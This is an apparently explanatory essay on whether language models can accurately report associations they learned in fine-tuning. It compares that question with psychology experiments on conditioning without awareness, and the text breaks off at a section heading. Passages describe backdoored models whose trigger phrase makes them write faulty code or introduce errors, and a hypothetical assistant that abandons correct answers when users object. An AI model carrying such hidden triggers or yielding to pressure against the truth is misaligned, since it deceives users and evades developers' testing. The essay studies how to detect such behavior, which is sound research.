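# Whether language models can report the associations they have learned

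## What a model learns and what it can say about it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It gets both its abilities and its habits from training on examples. Developers intend some of these habits, such as politeness. Others arise without anyone planning them, and a few come from people who have tampered with the training data. Researchers have begun to test whether a model, when asked, can correctly describe a habit that its training examples displayed but never described. Many of these tests come from psychology, where researchers have long disputed whether people can be conditioned without knowing it.

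Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Introspection Adapters* that further training can leave a model with behavior that is unexpected, deliberately harmful or hard to detect. Developers would therefore like to find unwanted behavior by asking the model about it, but this helps only if the model's answers are correct and stay correct when the behavior changes.

Much of this literature uses the word "awareness". *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), for example, defines self-awareness as a model's ability to describe its own behavior without being trained to describe it. Here the word means knowledge that shows up in reports or comparable tests, and implies nothing about experience. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) similarly note in *Self-Interpretability* that they use "introspection" to mean access to information, not conscious awareness.

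### How training changes a model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple, connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and the weights together determine what the model does with any given text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. During training, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the text that came next and adjusts the weights to make the correct continuation a little more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. The result is a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialized for any particular task.

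Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. In the simplest version each example is a pair: an input $x$ and the response $y$ that the model should give. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the aim as

$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\Phi$ stands for all the weights, $y_t$ for the piece of the response at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for the pieces before it. In words: find the weights that make the example responses as probable as possible, given their inputs. Developers also fine-tune by reinforcement learning, in which they reward some outputs and penalize others. That too makes some responses more probable and others less.

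Suppose a model is fine-tuned on a thousand pairs of flats, and the right answer is always the letter of the cheaper flat. Fine-tuning raises the share of pairs in which it picks the cheaper flat from 55% to 95%. Each adjustment to the weights makes the correct letter more probable. No adjustment rewards the model for stating that it chooses the cheaper flat, and the weights contain no such statement that a person could read. If the model can nevertheless report that it chooses the cheaper flat, that ability is a by-product of training it to pick letters.

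Full fine-tuning can change every weight. An adapter takes fewer resources to train. It is a small set of added weights that changes the model's behavior while the original weights stay fixed. Many of the experiments in this field use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a type of adapter introduced by Hu and colleagues. The model stores its weights in matrices, which are large grids of numbers. LoRA adds the product of two much thinner matrices, $B$ and $A$, to each chosen matrix $W_0$, so that the model computes with $W_0 + BA$. A matrix with 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, as in GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers. The smallest possible adapter for it, of rank 1, consists of one column and one row, which together hold 24,576 numbers. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training changes $B$.

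*LoRA Without Regret*, by researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. The paper compares how well the two methods learn, but it doesn't establish whether they store what they learn in the same way. This matters when an experiment on adapters is used as evidence about models in general.

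Adapters are useful for studying models' reports because an experimenter can detach what the model has just learned, or disable it one layer at a time, and see whether the behavior and the model's description of it change together. The adapter can also be small. According to *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions*, a single rank-1 adapter is enough to produce a model that describes its trained behavior.

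### What the model has in front of it when it answers

A model answering a question can draw on its weights and its context window. The context window is all the text the model can refer to while producing a response, including the response itself. *Context windows*, a guide from Anthropic for programmers who use its Claude models, compares the context window to working memory and distinguishes it from the text the model trained on.

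In a chat, a model appears to remember the earlier turns because the software passes the conversation in again with each new message. Products that seem to remember a user from one week to the next work on the same principle. The model writes a note in one conversation and the software inserts it at the start of a later one, as Anthropic explains in the tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. Without such notes, a fresh context window contains none of the model's earlier answers. It contains none of the training examples either. Some training text may survive in the weights well enough for the model to recite it, but the model has no record of its training to consult.

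If a model makes ten choices between flats and is then asked in the same context window what it looks for in a flat, it can infer the answer from those choices, as any onlooker could. Plunkett and colleagues therefore put each choice and each question about preferences in a separate window, so that a correct answer has to come from the weights or from clues in the wording of the question.

### Three kinds of learned association

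A learned association, in the sense used here, is a change that training makes in the probability of a response given an input:

$$P_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) \neq P_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)$$

The change has to be regular, meaning it holds over a whole class of inputs, including some that were not in the training data, so a model that has only memorized the answer to one question does not qualify. An experimenter can measure the change by counting responses, without assuming anything about internal processes, so the definition applies to people in conditioning experiments as well as to models.

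The simplest kind of learned association is an unconditional disposition or preference. Shenoy and colleagues built models with these, including one that always chooses to buy the cheapest home. The model has to be offered a choice of homes, but no special cue triggers the preference. Preferences can also come in degrees. Plunkett and colleagues' models learned to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, each of whom chose between options of a different kind, such as condos or refrigerators. Each character gave five features of the options, such as a condo's ceiling height, a weight between −100 and 100. To describe a preference like that correctly, the model has to get the size of each weight right as well as its direction.

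A conditional disposition depends on a cue. For example, one of Shenoy and colleagues' models introduces errors only when the task is to fix spelling. Researchers call a behavior that a particular input switches on a backdoor, and they call the input its trigger. Suppose a model writes faulty code only when the request contains a certain phrase. A tester who never types the phrase sees only sound code, so developers would like to be able to ask the model about such behavior. A full description has to name both the phrase and the fault, and a model might be able to report only one of them.

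The last kind is a latent fact, which the training data imply but never state. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on distances between known cities and an unnamed "City 50337", which together imply that the city is Paris. Answering from such material is called out-of-context reasoning, because the model combines information from its training that is absent from the prompt. Latent facts like this one are a useful comparison because they concern the world rather than the model's own behavior. They can be used to test whether training on indirect evidence can lead to a correct statement when the model isn't describing itself.

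### What counts as a report

A verbal report is an answer in words, or a choice among worded options, to a question about what one has learned or would do. "I usually take the cheaper flat" is a report. A set of numbers is also a report if the question asks for them. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, for example, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) had models state how heavily they weighted each of five features, on a scale from −100 to 100.

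A model that picks the cheaper flat shows the association without describing it, and it may not be able to describe it well. Atkinson and colleagues studied a model that, at one stage of its training, already chose much as its training intended but described those choices poorly.

A report is harder to distinguish from a model's prediction of its own next answer. A model asked whether its reply to some prompt would begin with a vowel could compute the reply internally and check the first letter, which Plunkett and colleagues call self-simulation. The prediction would be correct, but it would not show why the model gives that reply. A report, as meant here, states a regularity that holds across many inputs. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) suggest that this may be harder to produce because a property of a single reply is present in the computation that generates it,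 whereas a rate of behavior across many situations is not present in any single computation. They offer this as an interpretation of their results and did not test it directly.

The chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many current models write before they answer, is not a report either. These steps are part of doing the task, and nobody has asked the model to describe its habits in them. They also make reports harder to test, because they enter the context window as the model writes them. With enough room, a model could write out several imaginary choices of flat and infer its own preference from reading them. Atkinson and colleagues ran nearly all their tests with the reasoning mode off, and the model in Treutlein and colleagues' study named Paris without a chain of thought.

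### Three questions about a report

When a model reports an association it has learned, we can ask whether the report is accurate, whether it is about that model in particular, and whether the association causes the report.

Accuracy, which Atkinson and colleagues call faithfulness, is agreement between what a model reports and what it measurably does. The report is compared with the model's behavior, not with what its trainers intended. If the trainers wanted price to have a weight of 80 but its weight in the model's choices is 40, the accurate report is 40. Atkinson and colleagues estimated the actual weights statistically from the model's choices and then correlated them with the weights it reported.

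A model's report about itself can be accurate but equally true of all other models. Blandfort and Pawar test for this by asking a model how it would behave, then asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general". They also check how well other models' descriptions of themselves fit the model under study. If these generic controls predict its behavior as well as its own report does, asking the model about itself has added nothing.

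A model's report can be accurate without depending on the model's own behavior. Suppose an assistant, Model A, sometimes abandons a correct answer when the user objects. When asked how often, it says about one time in five, and more often on obscure subjects. Tests confirm both parts of the answer. But other assistants give the same figure for themselves, and Model A gives it again when asked about AI assistants in general. Its answer is right because it is a typical assistant and its training data contained plenty of text about typical assistants. If a quirk of its fine-tuning had made it give way three times in five, it would still have answered one in five. Such an answer doesn't help a developer who is looking for quirks.

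A report is grounded if the same internal process that produces the behavior also produces the report. Comsa and Shanahan include this in their definition of an introspective report. As quoted in *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, they require that the report be accurate and that a causal process link it to the state it describes. Atkinson and colleagues likewise reserve "introspection" for reports that are faithful and grounded.

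Model B, also invented, gives reports that are accurate and specific to it but not grounded. Its developers fine-tuned it on a series of gambles until it preferred long shots. When asked, it says it is risk-seeking, which is true. The answer is specific to Model B because the same model described itself as cautious before fine-tuning, as other assistants do. But the fine-tuning separately changed the model's choices and made "I am risk-seeking" a more probable answer to questions about risk. If an engineer undid only the change in its choices, Model B would start taking the safe option but still say it is risk-seeking.

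The case is adapted from Morris and Plunkett (2025), who named the problem in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. In causal bypassing, an intervention such as fine-tuning produces both an internal state and a correct report of it, but the report does not depend on the state. Atkinson and colleagues call such a model a correct confabulator.

Comparing Model B's answers with its choices will not expose it until the engineer intervenes. That may not matter much to a developer who only wants to know what the model does today, since the report is true. It does matter once the model is used in conditions unlike those of its training. Morris and Plunkett argue that training cannot supply a stored self-description for every possible situation, while a report that depends on the preference itself could, in principle, stay accurate in situations that nobody prepared the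 model for.

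## Whether people can be conditioned without knowing it

Psychologists have long asked whether a learned response and a correct report of it come from the same process, and they have mostly studied this through Pavlovian conditioning. An experimenter repeatedly presents a neutral signal, such as a tone, just before something unpleasant, such as a puff of air to the eye or a mild electric shock. After several pairings, the person blinks or sweats when the tone sounds, before the puff or shock arrives. Psychologists agree that this happens, but they disagree about whether it happens in people who do not know that the tone predicts the puff or shock.

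Researchers call the signal the conditioned stimulus, the unpleasant event the unconditioned stimulus, and the blink or sweating that the signal comes to produce the conditioned response. Most experiments also include a control signal that the unpleasant event never follows. Someone waiting for a shock may sweat at any sound, so experimenters look for a stronger response to the paired signal than to the control signal. They call this difference differential conditioning.

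### Asking people what they noticed

In these experiments, contingency awareness means knowing which signal goes with the unpleasant event. Experimenters most often measure it with a questionnaire after the conditioning is over. Mertens and Engelhard (2020), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for unaware fear conditioning*, found that 25 of the 41 studies they examined did this. The questions can run from general to specific so that the wording doesn't give the answer away. Pavlov, Menger and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning*, first asked people to describe what they had heard and felt, and only later asked whether a particular combination of events had predicted a loud noise. They counted people as aware if they could describe the pattern by the fourth question.

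People can forget what they knew by the time anyone asks, so other experimenters ask during the conditioning. Participants press a button whenever a puff of air seems likely, or move a cursor along a scale from "certain that no shock is coming" to "certain that a shock is coming".

People's answers do not always show clearly whether they were aware of the association. Jennen, Samaey and colleagues (2025), in *Fear learning and generalization in youth with early-stage transdiagnostic psychiatric symptoms*, questioned 121 young people about a conditioning task they had just finished. Two researchers sorted the answers and judged 76 people aware, 18 unaware and 27 uncertain. An experimenter who wants only two groups has to decide where to put the uncertain people, and in several of the studies below the conclusion depends on that decision.

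### One learning process or two

William Brewer argued in 1974 that the evidence did not support conditioning without awareness in adults, and Peter Lovibond and David Shanks reached a similar conclusion in a 2002 review. In 2009, Chris Mitchell, Jan De Houwer and Lovibond proposed a theory consistent with that conclusion. In their theory, a person who has been conditioned has formed a belief, such as that the tone comes before the puff. This belief is a proposition, meaning that it specifies how two events are related and can be true or false. A person can acquire it from experience, by reasoning or by being told. The same belief leads the person to blink and to answer the questionnaire correctly, so someone who blinks at the tone should be able to report the pairing if the experimenter asks properly.

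Several experiments support this view. Researchers conditioned people to expect a shock after one of two signals, then told them that no more shocks would follow it. After that, people no longer sweated more at that signal than at the other. A reflex built up over many pairings should take longer to fade than a belief, which can change as soon as people are told something new.

The rival position holds that people have two learning systems. Robert Clark and Larry Squire proposed this for eyeblink conditioning in 1998, and Douglas Schultz and Fred Helmstetter argued in 2010 that fear conditioning can also occur without awareness. One system forms conscious, reportable knowledge, and the other forms an automatic link that makes the tone trigger the blink but does not represent how the tone and puff are related. Ordinarily both systems learn the pairing, so most people who blink at the tone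 can also report it. But the two-system position, unlike the other position, predicts that some people who cannot report the pairing will still blink at the tone, and that a distracting task will impair people's knowledge of the pairing without affecting the blink.

Supporters of the second system also appeal to evolution. Animals with very simple nervous systems can be conditioned, presumably without conscious knowledge, and humans may have inherited the same mechanism. Mertens and Engelhard reply that researchers have credited some species with basic reasoning and awareness, so conditioning in animals may be less automatic than it looks. This reply is more convincing for animals such as rats than for simpler ones such as worms. But even if humans did inherit a simple mechanism, supporters would still have to show that it produces the responses that experimenters measure in human adults.

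Both sides agree that a demonstration of unaware conditioning would settle the matter. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that it would be "highly damaging to the propositional approach". Greenwald and De Houwer (2017) quote this in *Unconscious Conditioning*, where they try to provide such a demonstration.

### Blinking at a tone

Clark and Squire compared two conditioning procedures that differ in timing. In delay conditioning, the tone is still sounding when the puff arrives. In trace conditioning, the tone stops half a second to a second before the puff. In their 1998 and 1999 experiments, and in a 2005 experiment from the same group, some people's questionnaire answers showed no knowledge of which signal went with the puff. These people still blinked more at the paired signal with the delay procedure, but only the aware participants did so with the trace procedure.

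Clark and Squire explained the pattern by anatomy. When the tone and puff overlap, circuits in the cerebellum and brainstem can connect them on their own. When there is a gap, the person has to keep the tone in mind until the puff arrives, which relies on the hippocampus and neighboring areas that support conscious memory. *Learning and Timing of Voluntary Blink Responses Match Eyeblink Conditioning*, a study of deliberate blinking, cites further evidence from earlier work, in which amnesic patients who did not know how the tone and puff were related learned to blink as well as people with normal memory.

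Other laboratories have mostly failed to find the difference between the two procedures. *The role of contingency awareness in single-cue human eyeblink conditioning* (Weidemann, Lovibond and colleagues, 2013) lists six studies from 1974 to 2012 in which only aware people showed conditioning, whether or not there was a gap. Squire's group replied that telling two signals apart might require conscious memory even with the delay procedure, so a single tone with no control signal would be a purer test of the automatic system.

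Some results with a single tone supported the view that people can be conditioned without knowing it. Papka and colleagues (1997), in *Eyeblink Classical Conditioning and Awareness Revisited*, gave 140 adults a second task, such as tapping in time or watching a video, during the experiment. Among those who received paired tones and air puffs, reported awareness of the pairing was unrelated to how well they learned to blink. In a 2001 experiment by Squire's group, knowledge of the pairing after ten trials predicted later blinking with the trace procedure but not with the delay procedure.

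A single tone is hard to use as a test, however, because nearly everyone notices that a puff follows it. Weidemann, Lovibond and colleagues therefore disguised the pairing. They told 166 students that the experiment was about hearing. The students heard spoken letters at different volumes, then a tone, and had to say which letter matched the tone's volume. The tone came before a puff on 50 trials, a puff came without a tone on 25, and neither came on another 25. About half the students had the delay procedure and the rest had the trace procedure.

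Afterwards, 114 students correctly answered at least four of five questions about the pairing and were classed as aware. They showed stronger conditioning than the other 52, and the size of the difference did not depend on the procedure. The 52 unaware students blinked slightly more on trials with a tone, but this effect fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). It shrank further when the researchers classed only students with two or fewer correct answers as unaware, and they concluded that a few partly aware students had produced it. However, a weak effect is also harder to detect in a smaller group, so the stricter cutoff does not rule out a little unaware learning.

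The students also pressed a button whenever they expected a puff, which let the researchers estimate when 79 of them had worked out the pairing. These students blinked at the tone much more after that point than before it. They showed a slight conditioning effect beforehand, but their button presses showed an equally slight tendency to expect the puff. So there was no clear period in which the students had been conditioned to blink but did not yet expect the puff.

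All of this evidence is correlational. Two separate systems could appear linked because they learn the same pairing from the same trials. Weidemann, Satkunarajah and Lovibond (2016), in *I Think, Therefore Eyeblink*, addressed this by manipulating awareness directly. They trained 80 students on two tasks. In one, the students pressed a button when they heard a tone and did not press it when they felt a puff. In the other, they watched colored shapes and pressed a different button when a shape repeated. The researchers then interleaved the tasks, so that each shape ended with either a puff or a tone. One of the four shapes always came with the puff for three groups of 20, while for a fourth group the shapes did not predict which would come.

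The tasks forced everyone to attend to both the shapes and the puffs, which earlier experiments with distracting tasks had not guaranteed. The three groups with a real pairing differed only in their instructions:

| What the students were told | Aware afterwards | Blinking |
|---|---|---|
| Which shape came before the puff | 20 of 20 | Much more at the paired shape, from the first block of trials |
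| That the two tasks were related, but not how | 16 of 20 | A difference that grew over training |
| Nothing about a relation | 9 of 20 | No reliable difference from the group with no pairing |

In the two groups that were not told the answer, 25 students worked it out and ended up blinking as selectively as those who had been told. The other 15 showed no reliable sign of conditioning after 240 trials.

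The experiment establishes that telling people about the pairing increases conditioned blinking. Only the 15 unaware students provide evidence on whether conditioning can occur without that knowledge. The 95% confidence interval for their effect ran from −0.16 to 0.41 standard deviations, which is consistent with no learning or a modest amount. This is strong evidence against an automatic system that produces robust blinking whenever someone attends to two paired events, but weaker evidence against one that produces only a small effect.

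The informed students may also have blinked on purpose because they knew a puff was coming. The researchers used a standard method to remove deliberate blinks, discarding those that started early, kept the eye closed through the puff and were unusually large. However, *Learning and Timing of Voluntary Blink Responses Match Eyeblink Conditioning* indicates that deliberate blinks can resemble conditioned ones in both learning and timing. Any deliberate blinks that were not removed would exaggerate the link between knowing and blinking, but they could not explain why the unaware students failed to learn.

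### Sweating and startling

In fear conditioning the unpleasant event is usually a shock, and the most common measure is skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Some researchers also measure startle, the blink a person makes at a sudden burst of noise, which is stronger when the person is afraid. Skin conductance responds to any kind of anticipation, even of a harmless vibration, while startle grows only when the expected event is unpleasant.

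Schultz and Helmstetter looked for fear conditioning without awareness by making the signals hard to tell apart. People saw two striped patterns, one of which was followed by a shock. The patterns were clearly different for one group and nearly identical for the other. Throughout, people rated how strongly they expected a shock. In the group with clearly different patterns, both the ratings and skin conductance were higher for the pattern paired with the shock. In the other group, skin conductance still differed between the patterns but the ratings did not, so people seemed to have been conditioned without knowing it.

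Schultz and Helmstetter counted people as aware only if they rated the paired pattern above 75 out of 100 and the other below 25. With a cutoff of 50 for both patterns, only four of the ten people in the difficult group still counted as unaware. Schultz and Helmstetter found no difference in skin conductance between those four and the other six, but a difference would have been very hard to detect in groups that small.

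The other problem was the order of the trials. To avoid long runs, experimenters usually limit how many times in a row the same signal can appear. A shock then becomes more likely after a trial without one, so a person can come to expect it without telling the patterns apart. Singh, Dawson and colleagues (2013), in *Can human autonomic classical conditioning occur without contingency awareness?*, repeated the experiment with 66 people. They also found stronger skin conductance responses to the pattern paired with shock in people classified as unaware, but those people also expected the shock more when they saw that pattern. Both effects appeared when the patterns alternated and reversed when the same pattern came twice in a row, as expected if people were following the sequence.

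Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt (2014), in *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination*, repeated the experiment again and added a measure of startle. They analyzed 16 people who saw the easy patterns and knew which one predicted the shock, and 18 who saw the difficult patterns and did not know. Each person saw each pattern eight times. Skin conductance was higher for the pattern paired with the shock only in the aware group. But startle was stronger for the paired pattern in the two groups combined, and reliably stronger in the unaware group alone. The order of the trials did not seem to affect the startle result.

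Sevenster and colleagues concluded that fear learning involves at least two processes, one that produces expectations and sweating and a more automatic one that produces startle. Their earlier work supports this, because telling people that the shocks had stopped abolished the sweating but not the startle response. *Fear acquisition requires awareness in trace but not delay conditioning* (Weike, Schupp and Hamm, 2007) had also found startle conditioning that did not depend on awareness, but only when the signal and shock overlapped.

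These are the best results for a second system in fear conditioning, but they are based on small numbers of people. Weike and colleagues tested 32 people with each procedure, and only eight in each group were unaware. In Sevenster and colleagues' experiment, the startle effect in the unaware group was only just significant (p = 0.043). The aware group showed the effect early on but not over all eight trials, perhaps because they got used to the neutral patterns. The contrast in skin conductance is also uncertain, since a direct comparison of the two groups was not significant (p = 0.094).

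Eye movements offer another possible sign of learning before awareness. Hopkins, Schultz and colleagues (2015), in *Eye Movements Index Implicit Memory Expression in Fear Conditioning*, showed people a scene containing four household items. The version of one item, such as a white or gray pot, determined whether a shock would follow. People looked disproportionately at that item even before their ratings showed they knew the rule. This suggests that they had identified the relevant item early, but it does not show that they had learned which version was dangerous. They may also have suspected the pot for some time before giving a confident rating.

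### What the fear studies show together

Of the 41 studies that Mertens and Engelhard reviewed, 25 reported unaware conditioning under at least some conditions and 16 did not. In the 30 studies that supplied enough statistics, the average effect was moderate, at about half a standard deviation. But the typical study had only 18 unaware participants, and 38 of the 41 had not controlled for trial order.

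Mertens and Engelhard gave each study a point for each of four safeguards: hiding the pairing well, measuring awareness well, limiting flexibility in the analysis and controlling for trial order. Studies with more points were less likely to report unaware conditioning. Studies with positive results also seemed more likely to have been published. A standard correction for missing studies reduced the average effect by about a third, and the distribution of the significant results was no better than one would expect if there were little real effect. Mertens and Engelhard concluded that there is "no convincing evidence" for unaware fear conditioning.

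That conclusion does not rule out unaware conditioning. The corrected average was still above zero, although the faults that make the individual studies hard to interpret could have produced that result. Two of the four quality judgments also required considerable discretion, and the two raters often disagreed on them before discussion.

The review has less evidence about startle than about sweating. Mertens and Engelhard found no sign that unaware conditioning was more common with measures other than skin conductance. But 35 of the 41 studies used skin conductance, and no study directly compared it with another measure in a single statistical test. They could therefore easily have missed a real difference between sweating and startle.

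Pavlov and colleagues have since run a larger, preregistered experiment, recording electrical activity from the scalp. They made the pairing hard to notice so that enough people would remain unaware of it for a useful comparison. Participants heard the name of an animal or an item of clothing, felt a vibration on one hand, and then heard a sound. In the first phase, each category was paired with one hand, for example animals with the left and clothing with the right. In the second phase, half of the 220 trials broke this rule, and a loud noise followed every violation. Interviews showed that 50 people had worked out that violations predicted the noise and 31 had not.

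The electrical potential over the middle of the scalp slowly becomes more negative before an event that people expect. In the aware group, this shift was larger before the loud noise than before the neutral sound. In the unaware group, the difference was not significant. The main registered test compared this difference between the two groups, and it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.072). The groups differed more clearly in an analysis that Pavlov and colleagues had not planned. A slow brain rhythm called theta increased when a vibration signaled the loud noise, but only in the aware group.

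Pavlov and colleagues took their findings to support the view that fear conditioning, as measured by brain activity, cannot occur without awareness. Their design makes that hard to establish, because someone who believes there are two learning systems could accept every result. The vibration ended 0.8 seconds before the noise, which makes this a trace procedure, and Clark and Squire's theory also predicts no unaware learning across such a gap. Neither the word nor the hand predicted the noise by itself, so people had to learn a rule about the combination rather than a simple link between two events.

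In the recordings, people who later became aware already showed brain activity associated with closer attention in the first phase, before any vibration had signaled a loud noise. Attention may therefore lead both to noticing the pairing and to learning it. If so, awareness and conditioning could be associated without either causing the other. The aware and unaware groups did not differ in anxiety or the other personality traits that Pavlov and colleagues measured.

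### Findings that one process has trouble explaining

Pierre Perruchet reported a different kind of dissociation in 1985. In his procedure, a puff followed the signal on about half the trials, in an unpredictable order. After several puffs in a row, people tend to commit the gambler's fallacy and consciously expect a puff less on the next trial. But their conditioned blinks become more frequent, as they should if each pairing strengthens an automatic link. Everyone in such an experiment knows that puffs sometimes follow the signal, so the Perruchet effect is not learning without awareness. It is still hard to explain if a single belief drives both the expectation and the blink, because the two move in opposite directions.

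Weidemann and Lovibond have questioned whether the change in blinking reflects learning about the signal at all. Several recent puffs may make people more likely to blink at anything. If so, blinking would increase without the association getting stronger, and the effect would not bear on whether there is a second learning system. In 2016, Weidemann and colleagues described the point as contested and counted the Perruchet effect among a few notable results that do not seem to fit their own view.

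Greenwald and De Houwer answered more of the usual objections in their experiments. They disagreed when they began working together. Anthony Greenwald had found what looked like unconscious conditioning, while De Houwer had co-written the 2009 paper rejecting the idea. De Houwer agreed to become an author only if the effect could be reproduced in his own laboratory in Ghent, and his laboratory reproduced it in 2013.

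The participants sorted words at high speed, for example names into male and female. A string of four consonants flashed just before each name, between patterns of letter fragments that made it hard to see. During training, one string always preceded male names and another always preceded female names. The experimenters then paired strings and names at random. If people had learned the original pairing, they should make fewer mistakes when a name followed the string previously paired with its gender than when it followed the other string.

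Greenwald and De Houwer estimated how much conditioning people would show if they could not identify the strings at all. They found a reliable effect in eight of nine tests when the string was on screen for at least 58 milliseconds in both training and test. At 42 milliseconds or less, they found no effect that met their criterion. The effect was small, about four percentage points of accuracy in the largest experiment, which had 349 participants, none of whom had full knowledge of the pairing.

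A skeptic can object that visibility tests contain errors, so some people who score at chance may have seen the strings and could be responsible for the whole effect. Greenwald and De Houwer found that the few participants who could clearly see the strings showed no stronger conditioning than the rest, and that the effect remained after a statistical correction for errors in the visibility test. In one experiment, they also showed the strings for long enough to read and taught some people the true pairing and others its reverse. Almost everyone learned what they were taught, but which pairing they were taught made no difference to the conditioning. This result is particularly hard to reconcile with the idea that a conscious belief guided the responses.

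When Greenwald and De Houwer made the strings easy to see and lengthened the interval before the name from 75 to 375 milliseconds, conditioning now appeared in people who could report the pairing. For those with no awareness of it, the evidence favored no conditioning by odds of about 21 to 1 in the first block of test trials. So unconscious learning did not continue under these conditions, as it might have if it came from a general automatic system. It is also unclear whether participants had learned to link the string with a category, a particular word or merely a movement of the left or right hand. The experiments are good evidence for a narrow form of unaware conditioning, but they don't show that people acquire fears or blinks in the same way.

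Evaluative conditioning is a change in how much someone likes a thing after it has appeared with something pleasant or unpleasant. Advertisers rely on it when they put a product next to an attractive face. Field (2000), in *I like it, but I'm not sure why*, wrote that people generally had to be able to state which things had been paired before they showed conditioned sweating. Evaluative conditioning seemed to be an exception, because a growing number of studies suggested that people's likings could change even when they could not state the pairing. Field doubted those studies, partly because the usual measures of awareness might miss what people knew.

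The best-known demonstration came a year later from Michael Olson and Russell Fazio. They asked people to watch a stream of pictures and words for particular targets, as a security guard might. Cartoon characters in the stream regularly appeared with pleasant or unpleasant words and images. People came to prefer the character paired with pleasant items, even when they seemed not to have noticed the pairings.

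In 2021 Tal Moran and colleagues published a replication of this study, run in several laboratories with 1,478 adults and a plan registered in advance. When they excluded aware people by Olson and Fazio's original rule, they found a small change in liking, as the original study had. When they used any of three other rules for deciding who was aware, they did not detect the effect. The replication therefore reproduced the original result but weakened the case that the change happened without awareness. Weidemann and colleagues cite two experiments in which a distracting task reduced both awareness of the pairings and the change in liking, which gives the one-process view some further support.

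### Where the dispute stands

Most of the evidence links conditioning to awareness. People who can report a pairing usually show stronger conditioned responses than people who cannot, and telling people about the pairing can produce strong responses almost at once. The clearest exceptions come from Greenwald and De Houwer's experiments with hidden letter strings and, with weaker support, from studies of the startle response. In the Perruchet effect, people blink more at a tone after a run of trials with air puffs, even though they expect a puff less. This remains a problem for the view that one process produces both the response and the expectation, unless recent puffs turn out to increase blinking without any learned link to the tone.

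Both sides can explain away results that seem to contradict their theory. Those who believe in two systems can suppose that the automatic one was inactive in a given experiment, or that conscious knowledge was controlling it. Weidemann and colleagues point out that this leaves the automatic system with little to explain and makes it hard to refute. Those who believe in one process can suppose that any seemingly unaware person who learns was really aware and that the questionnaire missed it. This has often turned out to be true, but if they assumed it every time, no result could count against their theory.

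The results therefore depend heavily on how experimenters decide who was aware. Moving the cutoff on a rating scale reduced the number of people classed as unaware in Schultz and Helmstetter's difficult group to four, and changing the rule for awareness removed the effect that Moran and colleagues had reproduced. Selecting people as unaware after the fact also creates statistical problems, which Shanks (2016) examines in *Regressive research*.

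## What makes a test of awareness fair

Experiments that claim to show learning without awareness mostly rely on one argument: a person acts on an association but cannot state it, so the person must have learned it without awareness. Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, examined this argument across conditioning and several other kinds of learning. They accepted that people often cannot put into words what they have learned, but denied that this shows unconscious learning. Spelled out, the argument has four premises, and any of them can be false:

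| Premise | How it can be false |
|---|---|
| The person's behavior shows that they learned a particular association. | They learned something else that leads to the same behavior. |
| The person knows nothing about that association when tested. | The test was too small to detect what they know, or the experimenter picked out people who scored low by bad luck. |
| Someone who was aware of the association would have said so on the test. | The test gave them too few reminders, or they were unsure and kept quiet. |
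| Someone who is unaware at the time of the test was also unaware while learning. | They knew and then forgot. |

Forgetting matters less with language models, because a developer who questions one usually wants to know what it can report now. All the other problems arise for models too.

### Asking about the right association

Under Shanks and St. John's information criterion, experimenters must show that they asked about the knowledge that changed people's behavior before concluding that people are unaware of what they learned. Otherwise, experimenters may assume that people who got better at the task learned the association it was set up to teach, when they may have learned something else.

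In several experiments in the 1950s, experimenters asked people to say whatever words came to mind, and murmured "umhmm" after every plural noun. People began to say more plural nouns, but apparently could not say what the experimenter was approving of. In 1961 the psychologist Donelson Dulany showed that they were following a different rule, which was to stay in the same category as the previous word. Someone who said "emeralds", heard "umhmm" and went on to "rubies" had the wrong rule, but still produced another plural noun. If asked about plurals, this person would seem unaware, even though they knew which rule they were following. Psychologists call a rule a correlated hypothesis when it differs from the experimenter's rule but leads to much the same responses.

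People may also learn only part of the experimenter's rule. In a 1987 study by Pawel Lewicki and colleagues, people pressed a button to show which quarter of a screen contained a target. In each set of seven trials, the target's positions on the first, third, fourth and sixth trials determined its position on the seventh. Over thousands of sets, people got faster on the seventh trial, and they slowed down when the rule changed. To count as aware, they had to name one full set of four positions and the seventh position that followed from it. But Shanks and St. John found that the sixth position alone helped predict the seventh. When the sixth target was in one particular quarter, for example, the next was twice as likely to appear in either of two quarters as in either of the others. People could have used clues like this to respond faster without knowing any complete sequence.

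Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, apply the same criterion, which they call relevance, to an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. People chose among four identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the one farthest to the right. They said they had chosen it for its quality and denied that its position had influenced them. Newell and Shanks suggest that people looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the last. Because the pairs were identical, this procedure would end at the rightmost one, even though people were judging only quality. Similarly, someone who views a flat each day from Monday to Thursday can take the last one without being influenced by the day. On this account, people would have been right both to say that they judged quality and to deny that position influenced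 them.

A critic can nearly always think of some other rule that people might have been following. Shanks and St. John do this with an experiment by Frode Svartdal, in which people learned to press a button faster or slower but could not say that speed mattered. They suggest that people may have learned to rest their hand in a certain position, which happened to affect their speed. They admit that they are making this criticism after the fact. It shows that Svartdal had not ruled out a correlated hypothesis, whereas Dulany showed that people were actually following one.

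### Giving people a chance to show what they know

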